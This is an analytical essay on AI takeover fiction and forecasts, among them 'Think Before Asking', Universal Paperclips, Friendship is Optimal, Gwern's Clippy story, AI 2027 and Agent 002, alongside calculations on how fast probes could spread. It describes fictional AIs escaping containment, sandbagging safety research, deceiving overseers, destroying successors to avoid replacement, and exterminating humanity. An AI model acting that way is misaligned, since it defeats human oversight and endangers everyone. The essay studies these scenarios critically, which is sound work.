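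Sandberg doubted most methods of control. In Pop Rivett's thread he wrote that a system might get round strict rules by redefining their terms, and that built-in limits would either prevent useful work or be avoidable. He found giving the system good motives more promising, though he suspected this might only be because people are bad at thinking about such designs. He also suggested testing different systems, openly or in secret, and keeping the best behaved. Fornjot is a programme of secret tests, and it fails when one of the systems realises it is being tested.

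The Oracle's power comes much more from the rules of the game. It has a skill of 140 in programming AI and 120 in several other fields, on a scale where an expert such as Driscoll-Toyoda has 80. It can improve by five points an hour, so it could start a subject from nothing and surpass his level in less than a day. Sandberg mentions hardware, software quirks and diminishing returns as limits on this improvement, but tells the gamemaster to treat it as essentially unlimited for this adventure. Those limits are among the main reasons people give for doubting a fast takeoff, so the adventure can't be evidence against them.

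A gain of five points every hour is constant, so it is not an explosion in the usual sense. The rate also cannot apply all the time, because a week of it would add 840 points to every skill, far more than Sandberg lists. The Oracle presumably stops improving when it has no question to answer.

Hacking is similarly easy for the Oracle. Breaking into a person's brain implants by force normally takes a minute, but the Oracle does it in 36 seconds with a 90% chance of success. If it attacks four visitors, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one resists the first attempt. Once in, it can rewrite the person's mind in under a minute. It can also jam entanglement, which everyone else in the setting believes is impossible.

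These numbers at least give the players something to resist, whereas the TITANs have no such numbers. But Sandberg also advises the gamemaster on how to play something cleverer than any gamemaster. If the players do something unexpected, the gamemaster can decide that the Oracle had foreseen it. For example, if they blow up the main computer, it turns out that the Oracle moved elsewhere a few minutes earlier. This is an effective way to suggest great intelligence, but no real AI could change its earlier plans after seeing what its opponents did.

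### The proof in chapter 43

The escape of one oracle shows that one oracle was unsafe. To show that nobody can ever make a safe one, the Oracle supplies a proof, in a long report that readers can roughly follow but find disturbing to read. Sandberg prints the summary of its chapter 43, "Staged intelligence explosion stability". It has three main claims:

- The stages through which an AI can improve itself are extremely hard to map.
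- No method of self-improvement can guarantee that an AI keeps its original motives.
- Under seven definitions of safety, labelled A to G, the chance of failure at each stage is at least "Chaitin's omega-constant".

The mathematics here is invented but uses some real terms. The report calls the mapping problem "NP-hard", which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. But individual cases of NP-hard problems are often easy, and a problem can be NP-hard without being impossible to solve.

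Chaitin's constant is real too. It is the probability that a program chosen at random, bit by bit, eventually stops. No program can compute all its digits, and its value depends on the programming language. If a language required ten fixed, meaningless bits at the start of every program, the constant would be 1,024 times smaller. So "at least Chaitin's constant" could mean a large or negligible risk unless the proof specifies a language.

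Other parts have no mathematical content. Sandberg never states the seven definitions of safety or explains "rho-folding", the report's unit for growth in intelligence. The summary is not a theorem, because it lacks definitions and a derivation that anyone could check, and Sandberg presents it only as a prop for a game.

A real theorem from 1953, by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, may sound similar. It implies that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave in some particular way. That would rule out a universal safety test for AI. But people could still write a particular program in a way that lets them prove things about it, so the theorem leaves open whether a safe oracle is possible.

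The "No" is qualified even within the story. The report discusses imperfect ways to confine an oracle, as well as deliberately limited oracles, some of them enormously powerful. Driscoll-Toyoda also notes with some pride that his Oracle kept its original design while becoming superintelligent, which he believes nobody had demonstrated before. This is consistent with chapter 43, because an AI can keep its motives by luck even if no method guarantees it. The proof mainly serves the plot, by ruling out the possibility that a better team could have succeeded.

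### "The Last Question"

Sandberg later said that while writing the adventure he had subconsciously been thinking of Isaac Asimov's famous 1956 story *The Last Question*, which follows one question through ten trillion years. In 2061 two drunk technicians make a five-dollar bet about whether anyone could restart the Sun after it dies, and ask a giant computer, Multivac. It replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. As people spread across the galaxy and then the universe with ever more powerful computers, they keep asking the same question and always get the same reply.

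By the time people fill many galaxies, they no longer build the computers. Each computer spends a million years or more gathering data and then designs its successor. Here Asimov described recursive self-improvement, though a very slow form of it, three years before Good's report. The stars eventually go out and the last human mind merges with the final computer, which goes on thinking alone until it has the answer. Nobody is left to hear it, so the computer demonstrates it by saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!", and there is light.

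Both stories involve a casual question, a machine that keeps working on it and an answer on a cosmic scale. The important difference is that Asimov's computers can say they don't know. When humanity tells one of them to collect more data, it answers that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years, but it never dismantles stars to speed up the work. Sandberg's Oracle acquires whatever it needs to answer. If it could reply "insufficient data", it might have given that reply to the researchers' hidden question and stayed in its box.

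Asimov also lets people decide where to go, and the computers help them get the room and energy they want. With the Oracle, one person could commit everyone else to the project without realising it existed.

### Five endings

If the players understand the situation in time, they can leave with the surviving researchers and the evidence, and rescue the sect's stored members. Firewall may expose Naos or blackmail it into behaving. Driscoll-Toyoda could become a useful if ruthless recruit, though this would displease his original, who is still on Anbar.

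This is the good ending, but even if the Oracle is gone, the players may take home discoveries that lead somebody to build another. The base contains code that could start new oracles, and some of it resembles the TITANs' code. The report describes new ways to build seed AI, and a single footnote could keep researchers busy for decades. Some members of Firewall would want to use the report, while others would fear a trap hidden in the text.

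The players may instead destroy the moon and themselves. *Eclipse Phase* characters usually have stored copies of their minds, so they come back, but they don't remember what they learned. Firewall wouldn't know what happened either, and might send the same people to investigate again. The staff on Anbar could also set off the warhead once they realise they have been watching a simulation.

In the worst case, someone asks a dangerous question and a new TITAN gets loose. The next adventure is then about trying to stop it as habitats fall and refugees flee. The greatest threat to the new TITAN would be the Exsurgent virus, the alien trap that turned the original TITANs against humanity. An infected visitor could also give the virus to the Oracle on Fornjot, since the Oracle doesn't protect itself while it waits. The infection might destroy the Oracle or leave a superintelligence under the virus's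 control.

In the last possible ending, none of it happened, and Firewall was testing the players in a simulation. Sandberg calls this ending truly annoying but admits that it suits an adventure about worlds inside worlds. It also puts the players in the Oracle's position of being tested without being told the real question.

### What happened when people played it

In September 2011 the podcast Role Playing Public Radio released a recording of its players playing the adventure. The forum member CodeBreaker told other players about it in *New EP Actual Play (RPPR)*, and Sandberg joined the discussion. The recording was the third playthrough he had encountered, after the first playtest and a game with another group of friends. With those friends he used the simulation ending. They hurried through the part on Fornjot, mostly because they never worked out what was going on. The podcast's group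 took much longer over it and reached what he called a "magnificent if cerebral reveal". He also decided that his mission briefing contained far too much information.

Other groups had mixed success. The podcast Total Misanthropy (2012) cheerfully announced that its players had completely botched the adventure. In *Introducing The RPG X-Cast, an Eclipse Phase Podcast (Actual-Play)*, Sentenial wrote that a group in Hong Kong needed three sessions because side quests distracted it. Sentenial thought the story ended well. In 2020 the podcast Twin Cities by Night adapted the adventure to the game's second edition. In *Episode 433 Eclipse Phase Think Before Asking Chapter 9* (2020), the players found a robot and lethal radiation between them and the nuclear charge. The episode's summary says they considered collecting what minds and information they could and leaving. It describes the last decision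 as one between knowledge and safety, but doesn't reveal which they chose.

Walking away is more sensible than it sounds, because the Oracle does nothing until someone asks it a question. Leaving is safe as long as nobody else comes, but the players found the moon by following a trail, and others could follow it too.

These few groups can't show how most people would behave around an oracle, because they chose to play, knew they were in a horror story, and had a warning in the title. The run with Sandberg's friends still suggests that people can go through the whole situation without recognising what the danger is.

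MirrorField, another player in CodeBreaker's thread, called the adventure nearly good enough to sell and praised it for having no obvious villain, but he thought the danger should stay local. He suggested that if someone asked for the *last* digit of pi, the Oracle would burn into their mind a proof that there isn't one.

He is probably right about that question, which has a short and complete answer. But his objection doesn't apply to Sandberg's example, a request for digits, which has no such answer. MirrorField's doubt about the scale of the danger is harder to dismiss. Sandberg replied that the Oracle was "by no means omnipotent" and that the major powers could probably stop it if it got loose, though the process would be nasty. On that view, the Oracle would try to convert the galaxy but might not get far beyond Saturn. Sandberg later published calculations on how far and how fast a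 civilisation's machines could spread if nobody stopped them.

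## From 2012: stories that follow the AI into space, and how fast it could spread

In the worst ending of *Think Before Asking*, the Oracle escapes from its small moon, and Sandberg leaves what happens next to another adventure. Several later works start from roughly that point and follow an AI across a galaxy or farther. Their writers had to decide why an AI would want so much space. Most said less about how long it would take to spread that far, which Sandberg and a colleague calculated in 2013.

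### *Friendship is Optimal*

In late 2012 a writer using the name Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal*, fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. In the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game set in Equestria, where the cartoon's ponies live. Hanna, a leading AI expert, runs the studio that makes it. She wrote an AI called Loki for an earlier game, and the studio shut it down when it showed signs of trying to take over the world. For the new game she builds CelestAI, which plays the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia. Its only goal is "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies".

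Hanna relies on rules about how CelestAI may treat people, and nobody confines it. The entry for *Friendship is Optimal* on TV Tropes, a fan wiki, describes how CelestAI gets round these rules. It invents a way to upload human minds into the game, a process that destroys the body. It may not force anyone to upload, and it needs spoken or written consent. But the rules don't require people to be sober or to understand what they are agreeing to. Lars, who is in the business for the money, agrees after CelestAI gets him drunk.

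Uploading then becomes harder to refuse, because people with essential but unpleasant jobs leave for Equestria and the world gets worse for everyone who stays. CelestAI also protects itself from competition by deleting copies of Hanna's research from the internet and persuading programmers who could build a rival to upload. It destroys one rival that was about to release a plague that would fix everyone's face in a smile.

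The last man on Earth refuses to upload and eventually dies. CelestAI then turns the planet into computers to run the game, and goes on to the solar system, the Milky Way and other galaxies. It uploads one alien species that happens to meet its definition of "human" and destroys others that do not. The story ends with CelestAI intending to use all the matter in the universe.

Hanna gave CelestAI rules about people but forgot to limit its use of matter. More computers let CelestAI satisfy its players a little better, so it has no reason to stop adding them, much like Sandberg's Oracle with the digits of pi. TV Tropes mentions hints that Hanna mostly knew what would happen and preferred it to letting somebody else's worse AI win. If so, her bet was similar to the one Driscoll-Toyoda made on Fornjot.

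Some readers rather like the result. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay about the ways AI could go wrong, calls the novella "quasi-utopian" because CelestAI designs a circle of friends for each person. TV Tropes complains that readers sometimes miss the warning. It is easy to miss because the aliens die far away and much of the story follows uploaded people who are enjoying themselves.

Iceman later rejected the story as a prediction, writing in the post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" Iceman was criticizing the picture of AI associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In that picture, an AI has a formula for what it values and works out for itself that it should become more intelligent. Iceman pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo and the language model GPT have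 no such formula and weren't agents.

The remark about agents is out of date, because by 2026 AI companies were running language models as agents on long tasks. The remark about formulas has held up better, because companies train these models with large amounts of text and feedback rather than typing in one sentence for them to maximise. A real AI is therefore unlikely to go wrong because of a careless sentence like Hanna's. But it could still pick up an unintended goal in training, and that goal might also have no upper limit.

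### *Universal Paperclips*

In 2003, Nick Bostrom described the most famous example of a goal without an upper limit. People tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, and takes over the world because that is the best way to make more paperclips. It won't let anyone switch it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and it eventually uses people's bodies as raw material. Bostrom calls this a toy model and says the goal could be almost anything.

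Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, released a free browser game based on the idea, *Universal Paperclips*, in October 2017. He had planned to spend a weekend on it to learn a programming language, but it took nine months. The player is the AI and does everything by pressing buttons.

1. At first the player makes one paperclip per click. Selling them pays for machines that make more, and then for advertising and computing power. The AI improves itself, plays the stock market and buys out its competitors. It gives its supervisors hundreds of millions in cash to keep them content, and then releases a fleet of "hypnodrones" that it has been holding back.
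2. With people out of the way, drones collect matter and factories turn it into paperclips, until the Earth is gone.
3. The player launches self-replicating probes to do the same everywhere else. Some of them undergo "value drift", which means they stop caring about paperclips. These Drifters become numerous enough to fight a war against the AI.

Once the AI has turned the rest of the universe into paperclips, the Drifters offer it a new start in a parallel universe. The player can accept, or refuse and dismantle the remaining probes, drones and factories to make the last few paperclips. The final total is 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

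Yudkowsky thought the game got the central idea right, because the AI waits until its hypnodrones are ready and so never has to fight a long war with people. The AI's supervisors could presumably have stopped it early on, but it was making everyone rich.

Lantz has said that human brains aren't built to understand exponential growth, and that the game gives players a feel for it. To illustrate this growth by counting doublings, suppose a paperclip weighs one gram.

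| Point in the game | Paperclips made | Doublings since the first one |
|---|---|---|
| The business is doing well | 4,000 | 12 |
| The Earth is used up | 6 × 10²⁷ | 92 |
| The universe is used up | 3 × 10⁵⁵ | 184 |

When the player has used up the Earth, the paperclip count has gone through half its doublings, but the player has made only one in every 5 × 10²⁷ of the final total. Each stage makes the previous one look trivial, including the stage in which humanity lost control. Players also spend long periods waiting for enough money, material or computing power to buy the next invention, after which the numbers shoot up again. The takeoff feels like a series of stalls, and anyone watching during a stall might think the takeoff was over.

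About 450,000 people played in the first 11 days, most of them to the end. Lantz compared playing to being the AI, since a player also becomes completely absorbed in an arbitrary goal that somebody else chose. The comparison has some force against the common objection that a superintelligence would be too clever to care about paperclips, because these players knew the goal was silly and pursued it for hours anyway.

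### The *Horizon* games

In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), by Guerrilla Games, the disaster happened about a thousand years before the player arrives. Faro Automated Solutions lost control of military robots that copied themselves and consumed living matter. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck led Zero Dawn, a project that left an AI called GAIA running after all life on Earth was gone. GAIA eventually deactivated the robots, built new machines to repair the planet, and brought back life from stored DNA. Ted Faro sabotaged the archive that would have taught the new humans their history, to hide his responsibility for the disaster. The new humans live in tribes and hunt GAIA's machines for parts.

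Someone did find a way to shut the robots down, but too late to help anyone who was alive when they got loose. The robots' fuel also limits how far they can spread. If they can run only on living matter, they can strip a planet but have no fuel on the way to the next one.

The next crisis comes from HADES, a safeguard program in Sobeck's project that would wipe out a failed attempt to restore life so that GAIA could try again. A transmission of unknown origin makes HADES go rogue. GAIA arranges for the birth of Aloy, a clone of Sobeck, then destroys itself in a failed attempt to stop HADES. Aloy grows up and defeats HADES before it can use the old robots to exterminate life again. A man named Sylens then secretly captures what is left of HADES because he wants to know who sent the transmission.

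The sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), explains the signal. A group of billionaires called Far Zenith had escaped to the star Sirius during the original disaster and greatly extended their lives. One of their experiments in uploading minds failed and produced Nemesis, which destroyed their colony. The survivors fled back to Earth, planning to steal GAIA and settle somewhere Nemesis didn't know about. Nemesis had sent the signal to deny them a refuge on Earth. By the end, Aloy and her allies have killed the surviving Zeniths, but Nemesis is on its way.

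The game handles distance unusually well, showing that an AI that can send instructions to machines at its destination does not have to wait for its own ships. Sirius is 8.6 light-years away, so the signal took 8.6 years to reach Earth, but it could do harm as soon as it arrived because HADES was already there to receive it. Nemesis has to travel there physically. Suppose that it left when the signal did and that Aloy, born after the signal arrived, is now 20. Nemesis has then been travelling for more than 28 years and still hasn't arrived, so its average speed must be below about 30% of the speed of light.

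### SafeSurf

*Pantheon* is an animated television series by Craig Silverstein, based on short stories by Ken Liu. Its two seasons, from 2022 and 2023, are mostly about uploaded human minds. When several governments start using these minds as weapons, the internet goes down worldwide. The US government restores it with SafeSurf, a program that hunts and destroys uploaded minds. SafeSurf came from the tracking software of an engineer named Peter Waxman, who worries that officials are adding AI to it, which would make it harder to control.

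SafeSurf succeeds in killing several uploaded minds, including some that the main characters were trying to help. Twenty years later, many people have chosen to upload, and the authorities keep SafeSurf in a guarded data centre, where it has become conscious. Julius Pope, a former technology executive, leads a violent movement against uploaded minds, partly out of spite because he can't become one. His group attacks the data centre, and Pope frees SafeSurf and connects it to the internet.

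In the last episode, SafeSurf turns against humans, as Rotten Tomatoes also summarises it. It kills Pope and many others. Caspian, one of the heroes, can talk to SafeSurf because his uploaded mind has traces of it. SafeSurf asks to live among the uploaded minds, but they refuse. Caspian persuades it to go into space to learn and develop, and then dies from the traces it left in him.

Centuries later, Maddie, who loved Caspian, has uploaded herself and built a shell of machinery around a star. She uses it to run billions of simulated worlds, hoping to bring him back. SafeSurf returns, far more advanced, and reveals that it has been guiding her out of gratitude to Caspian. Maddie and Caspian choose to forget everything and start again in a simulation, on the day of the first episode.

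SafeSurf resembles Vinge's Mailman, another security program that outgrew its purpose, but a person has to carry it past its guards. It also leaves Earth for an unusual reason. CelestAI and the paperclip AI go into space because they want more matter, whereas SafeSurf goes because it has been refused a home and somebody suggests leaving instead. Earth is safe only because SafeSurf agrees to go, and nothing in the plot would have stopped it from staying or from coming back less friendly.

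### *Eternity in six hours*

None of these works explains in much detail how a machine would reach the stars. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined whether one solar system could send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. They wrote about a civilisation, but an escaped AI would use the same machinery.

Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to design things that known physics allows and that future people could plausibly build, without claiming to know when. They make two large assumptions: people can eventually copy anything that nature does, and machines can do any task that a person can. The first implies that self-replicating machines and AI are possible, and the second that a small machine could take a planet apart given enough time. The plan has four main parts.

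1. **The replicator.** Each probe delivers a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build everything else there. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a tree. They also repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator, the size of a cautious design from 1980.
2. **The brakes.** A launcher at home gives the probe its speed, but the probe has to carry the rocket that stops it. To stop a payload m₁ from speed v, it needs a starting mass m₀ = m₁ exp(artanh(v/c)/s), where c is the speed of light and s measures the rocket's efficiency. For nuclear fission s is about 0.04, so stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes.
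3. **The spares.** At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. They allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at lower speeds.
4. **The power.** Machines dismantle Mercury and turn half of it into mirrors that orbit the Sun and collect its light. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and use the energy to launch material for more collectors. This takes 31 years, but most of the planet disappears in the last four.

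| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

In the last row, the expansion of the universe slows the probes, which might work for the most distant galaxies. The paper's title comes from the fusion row. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a President of the Solar System asking everyone to turn off their virtual reality for six hours so that humanity can colonise the universe. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journey.

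The expansion of the universe also limits how far an AI could spread, because distant galaxies are receding too fast for a probe launched now ever to catch them. Even at 99% of the speed of light, probes could reach only about 2% of the roughly 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. The AI in *Universal Paperclips* could never convert the other 98%.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that their assumptions about rockets and dust are the most vulnerable. For example, if the fission engine released half as much energy from its fuel as they assume, the rocket formula would give a launch mass of nearly 10,000 tonnes instead of 31. They leave out other ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the destination galaxy's magnetic field, which partly offsets this.

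They warn that ten times as many large dust particles would make it hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours. Their own formula, however, implies that the plan would lose its most distant targets but keep a great many others. The number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with distance and dust density. With ten times the dust, a galaxy 326 million light-years away would need only two or three probes, while the farthest galaxies would need several hundred trillion each.

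### Why nobody has arrived

Armstrong and Sandberg asked what this implies about aliens. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. If travel between galaxies is easy, the puzzle extends to civilisations in many other galaxies. Travelling at half the speed of light, civilisations in 2.6 million galaxies could have reached Earth if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of the speed of light, and setting out five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million.

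They also argue that at least some members of a civilisation would want to go. Even if most preferred to stay at home, a religious group might want to spread or a persecuted one might want to escape. The rest might then send probes everywhere first, as a kind of police force. An AI with a single goal would have fewer internal disagreements, but almost any goal like CelestAI's would also give it a reason to spread.

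This strengthens Miller and Felton's argument that the silence of the sky is evidence about runaway AI. If such AIs were common in any of those galaxies, at least one should have reached us by now. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that probes that kill young civilisations would need so few resources that they could be put everywhere, so humanity's survival is evidence against them. It is weaker evidence against probes that wait quietly, like those that infect the TITANs in *Eclipse Phase*.

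Later replies have mostly questioned the puzzle rather than the engineering. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which Sandberg co-wrote five years later, argued that scientists know so little about how life and intelligence arise that an empty universe shouldn't surprise anyone. The forum answer *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* notes the connection and adds that whether people could colonise space is still worth knowing. Another forum post, *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, argues that advanced life is extremely rare at first and becomes common much later. On that view, humanity is among the first 1% of civilisations of its type, so few others have had time to send anything.

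If either reply is right, people can learn little from the silence about whether AIs tend to escape and spread, because there may not have been any AIs. It also means nobody has shown that the journey is possible.

### Weeks to grow, millennia to travel

Growth and travel are calculated differently. If a 1 kg machine builds a copy of itself every week, and each copy does the same, their total mass after n weeks is 2ⁿ kg.

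| What the machines would match in mass | Mass | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fornjot, if it is mostly ice | about 10¹⁴ kg | 47 weeks |
| The carbon in all living things on Earth | about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg | 49 weeks |
| A very large asteroid | 10²⁰ kg | 66 weeks |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 78 weeks |

This works only if the machines have enough material and energy. Machines on Mercury that had to lift every new kilogram into space would need about 9 million joules for each one. Even if they used all the sunlight that falls on the planet with no waste, they could not keep doubling weekly beyond week 54, when they would have a mass of about 2 × 10¹⁶ kg, less than a thousandth of the mass of the asteroid in the table. To continue at that rate, they would need collectors in space. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that processing material and placing the collectors takes five years, which is the main reason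 their plan for Mercury takes decades.

Travel doesn't speed up in the same way. The main disc of the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 200,000 years to cross it. Whether its makers spent 66 weeks or 31 years preparing for launch makes almost no difference to the total time.

If a probe travelled 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, and spent 31 years at each stop building its successor, it would need 510,000 years to cross the galaxy. If each stop took 500 years, the replication time of the 1980 design, it would need 5.2 million years. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid most of this delay by sending probes straight to their final destinations, so that two or three rounds of launches reach nearly every star.

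They add that fewer rounds would give the colonies less opportunity to evolve away from their founders' values. This helps with only part of the problem of the Drifters, because a 30-gram replicator still has to double about 71 times to reach 10²⁰ kg at its destination, and each copying is another chance for an error. The probes would need to copy themselves very reliably even if each made only one journey.

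A limit on speed eventually prevents exponential growth. An AI spreading in all directions fills a sphere, and if the edge moves at a constant speed, the volume grows with the cube of the time. To double its volume, the AI has to increase its radius by 26%. After 100,000 years of expansion, the next doubling takes another 26,000 years, and the one after that takes longer. The second half of the doublings in *Universal Paperclips* takes place in space, so it would be much slower than the first half.

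The people at the destination might have some warning, because the light from a launch travels faster than the probe. If the distance is d light-years, the probe's speed is v and the speed of light is c, the warning lasts d(c/v − 1) years. A probe that leaves from 100 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 101 years after its launch, one year after the light.

| Distance | Warning at 50% of light speed | Warning at 80% | Warning at 99% |
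|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 25,000 years | about 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | about 25,000 years |

These figures assume that somebody is looking in the right direction and understands what they see. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that people would notice one star in a distant galaxy disappearing behind a shell of collectors. They also think a probe's braking would be brief and easy to miss. A civilisation might therefore fail to use thousands of years of warning.

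Inside a solar system the situation is reversed. A machine leaving Fornjot at 1% of the speed of light would reach the Earth in less than a week, so the outcome depends on how fast it can grow and whether anyone can stop it before it does. If the Oracle set out to compute pi, the major powers near Saturn would have to deal with it within months, while people on the other side of the galaxy could not hear about it for tens of thousands of years.

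Few writers want a war in which the news takes that long, so they let their characters travel or communicate faster than light. Vinge's characters can do this in the outer Zones, while those in *Eclipse Phase* and the *X* games use gates. This also removes the limit that the speed of light puts on an AI's growth. If each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars had a gate beside it, an AI that doubled its number of star systems every week would have them all in 38 weeks. Without gates, it would need 200,000 years to cross the galaxy at half the speed of light.

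*Friendship is Optimal* and *Pantheon* skip over the delay. In *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI's probes travel slower than light, but by then no people remain outside its game. TV Tropes notes that the wait doesn't bother an immortal AI with enough computers to run the game in the meantime.

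## From 2022: stories written as forecasts, beside real incidents

Writers who followed an AI across the galaxy usually hurried through its first weeks. From 2022, several people who work on or study AI wrote stories that covered this early period in detail. They began in laboratories much like the real ones, gave many of the steps an hour or a date, and reached outer space only at the end. The dates make the stories easier to check. By late 2026 some of those dates had passed, and real AI systems had got out of where their makers meant to keep them.

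### A takeover in a week

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern tries to write a fast takeoff using only kinds of AI and effects that researchers already knew about. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook reruns an old experiment because a reviewer wants error bars, then goes out drinking. An international agreement requires notice and ethical review for very large training runs, but this one is below the limit, so nobody reviews it. The agreement followed an accident with an AI called FluttershAI, whose name, like *Friendship is Optimal*, draws on *My Little Pony*.

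At three in the morning, the program, HQU, becomes able to think of itself as an agent in a world. Its training text includes a story about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers to produce paperclips. HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001%. But Clippy's reward is so enormous that even this small chance pushes HQU towards acting as Clippy would, and it treats each such choice as further evidence that it is Clippy.

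HQU has live internet access because the company wants agents that can use real websites. It copies itself to a badly protected outside computer without setting off the alarms. HQU, which has now become Clippy, cannot tell whether anyone has noticed. The researcher is asleep, but the company has an undeserved reputation for care, so Clippy assumes that its makers keep careful logs. It decides that hiding is too risky and grows as fast as it can, which starts the fast takeoff.

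Over the weekend Clippy steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and breaks into about a billion devices. On Monday a government AI called LevAIthan, whose builders keep it safe by making people check its reasoning, works out what is happening. In its report, it tells the managers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They are not authorized to push it, so they run the analysis again, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan during the second run. By the following Friday an improved Clippy matches or exceeds the best human minds at almost everything, and it then kills people with swarms of tiny machines. Within a month it launches the remaining nuclear missiles towards the stars, in case anyone there might threaten its reward.

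The missiles are partly a joke, since an intercontinental missile reaches about 7 km/s with its normal load and leaving the Earth takes about 11 km/s. Gwern's reading list includes a serious paper by Armstrong and Sandberg on reaching other galaxies.

Gwern works out the computing more carefully. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each as powerful as at least eight ordinary devices. Clippy can spare about half a billion devices for research, and Gwern estimates that a week of this is 100,000 times HQU's total. That is right if Clippy has the devices all week, but it gets them only on the third day, so 75,000 would be more accurate. This difference is minor compared with the assumption that phones and home computers scattered across the internet can train one huge model within days. Gwern addresses this by having Clippy discover a far better training method, and the week's timetable depends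 on that discovery.

Some readers complained that some of the technical jargon was wrong or there only to impress. One asked why the larger AIs of the time had not already taken over if a modest experiment could. In the story, Gwern explains this by giving HQU unusually stable training and some luck. That is fair enough for a story meant to stretch the imagination, but it leaves unclear how likely such luck would be.

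### Agent-4 stays where it is

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) made the bolder claim that their scenario was their best guess about what would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

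A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI to help build the next. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50%. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, and would go faster with more computers for experiments. Training has given Agent-4 the goals of succeeding at tasks, continuing to grow and avoiding shutdown, with almost no concern for people.

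Control then fails in stages:

1. Agent-3, a weaker AI that monitors Agent-4, finds that random noise makes Agent-4 *better* at some safety research. It looks as if Agent-4 has been using part of its ability to sabotage the work.
2. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4. The managers reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a Chinese rival is two months behind.
3. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
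4. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.
5. Agent-5 becomes the favourite adviser of officials and generals. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart later persuade their governments to replace them both with a single AI. They say it will guarantee peace, but it serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its factories. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material to build satellites around the Sun. A trillion tonnes is about ten times the mass of Saturn's moon Fornjot but one part in 330 million of Mercury's, so this is a slow start compared with what Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

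Agent-4 never breaks out of its data centre. "Why would it?" AI 2027 asks, since an AI that appears loyal will get more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. In most earlier stories, the AI's escape was the disaster. OpenBrain's AI gains influence without leaving, because its owners bring the world's decisions to it. Containment fails by committee decision, much as it failed when Forbin agreed to connect Colossus to Guardian.

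In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. These lead to a trustworthy superintelligence, which secretly bargains with its Chinese rival over space and gets most of the resources there. Rockets start launching around 2030, this time with people aboard. AI 2027 explicitly does not recommend this path, which needs luck and leaves a small committee holding enormous power. Both endings reach space at about the same time because in both, superintelligent AI quickly builds a robot economy.

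### Two more stories from 2025

An AI narrates Jakub Growiec's story *Agent 002* (2025). A company called Misanthropic releases the AI, Agent 002, as an assistant on Christmas Eve 2028. Agent 002 has been helpful for some time when it learns that the company is training Agent 003. It expects either that 003 will destroy everyone or that people will switch 002 off to make room. It wipes 003, copies itself to computers on several continents and sabotages rival projects.

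Unlike Clippy, Agent 002 nearly loses. People bomb its data centres, cut undersea cables and destroy robots that it can't easily repair. It then releases a deadly virus. About 9% of the population prove resistant and another 4% are never exposed, which leaves roughly a billion people under its rule. It plans to reduce that number further by discouraging the survivors from having children. At the end of the story it is designing spacecraft but still hasn't decided what to use the universe for.

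Growiec's prologue includes the complaint that people can only imagine minds like their own, yet his AI narrator feels stressed, guilty and unappreciated throughout the story. In an author's note, Growiec calls the AI's consciousness a literary device and says that the danger would come from its intelligence and ability to act. This accounts for the narrator's feelings, but the plot also depends on its fear of replacement. As Omohundro argued, an AI could have a reason to prevent its replacement without feeling fear, so the plot would still work without the narrator's distress.

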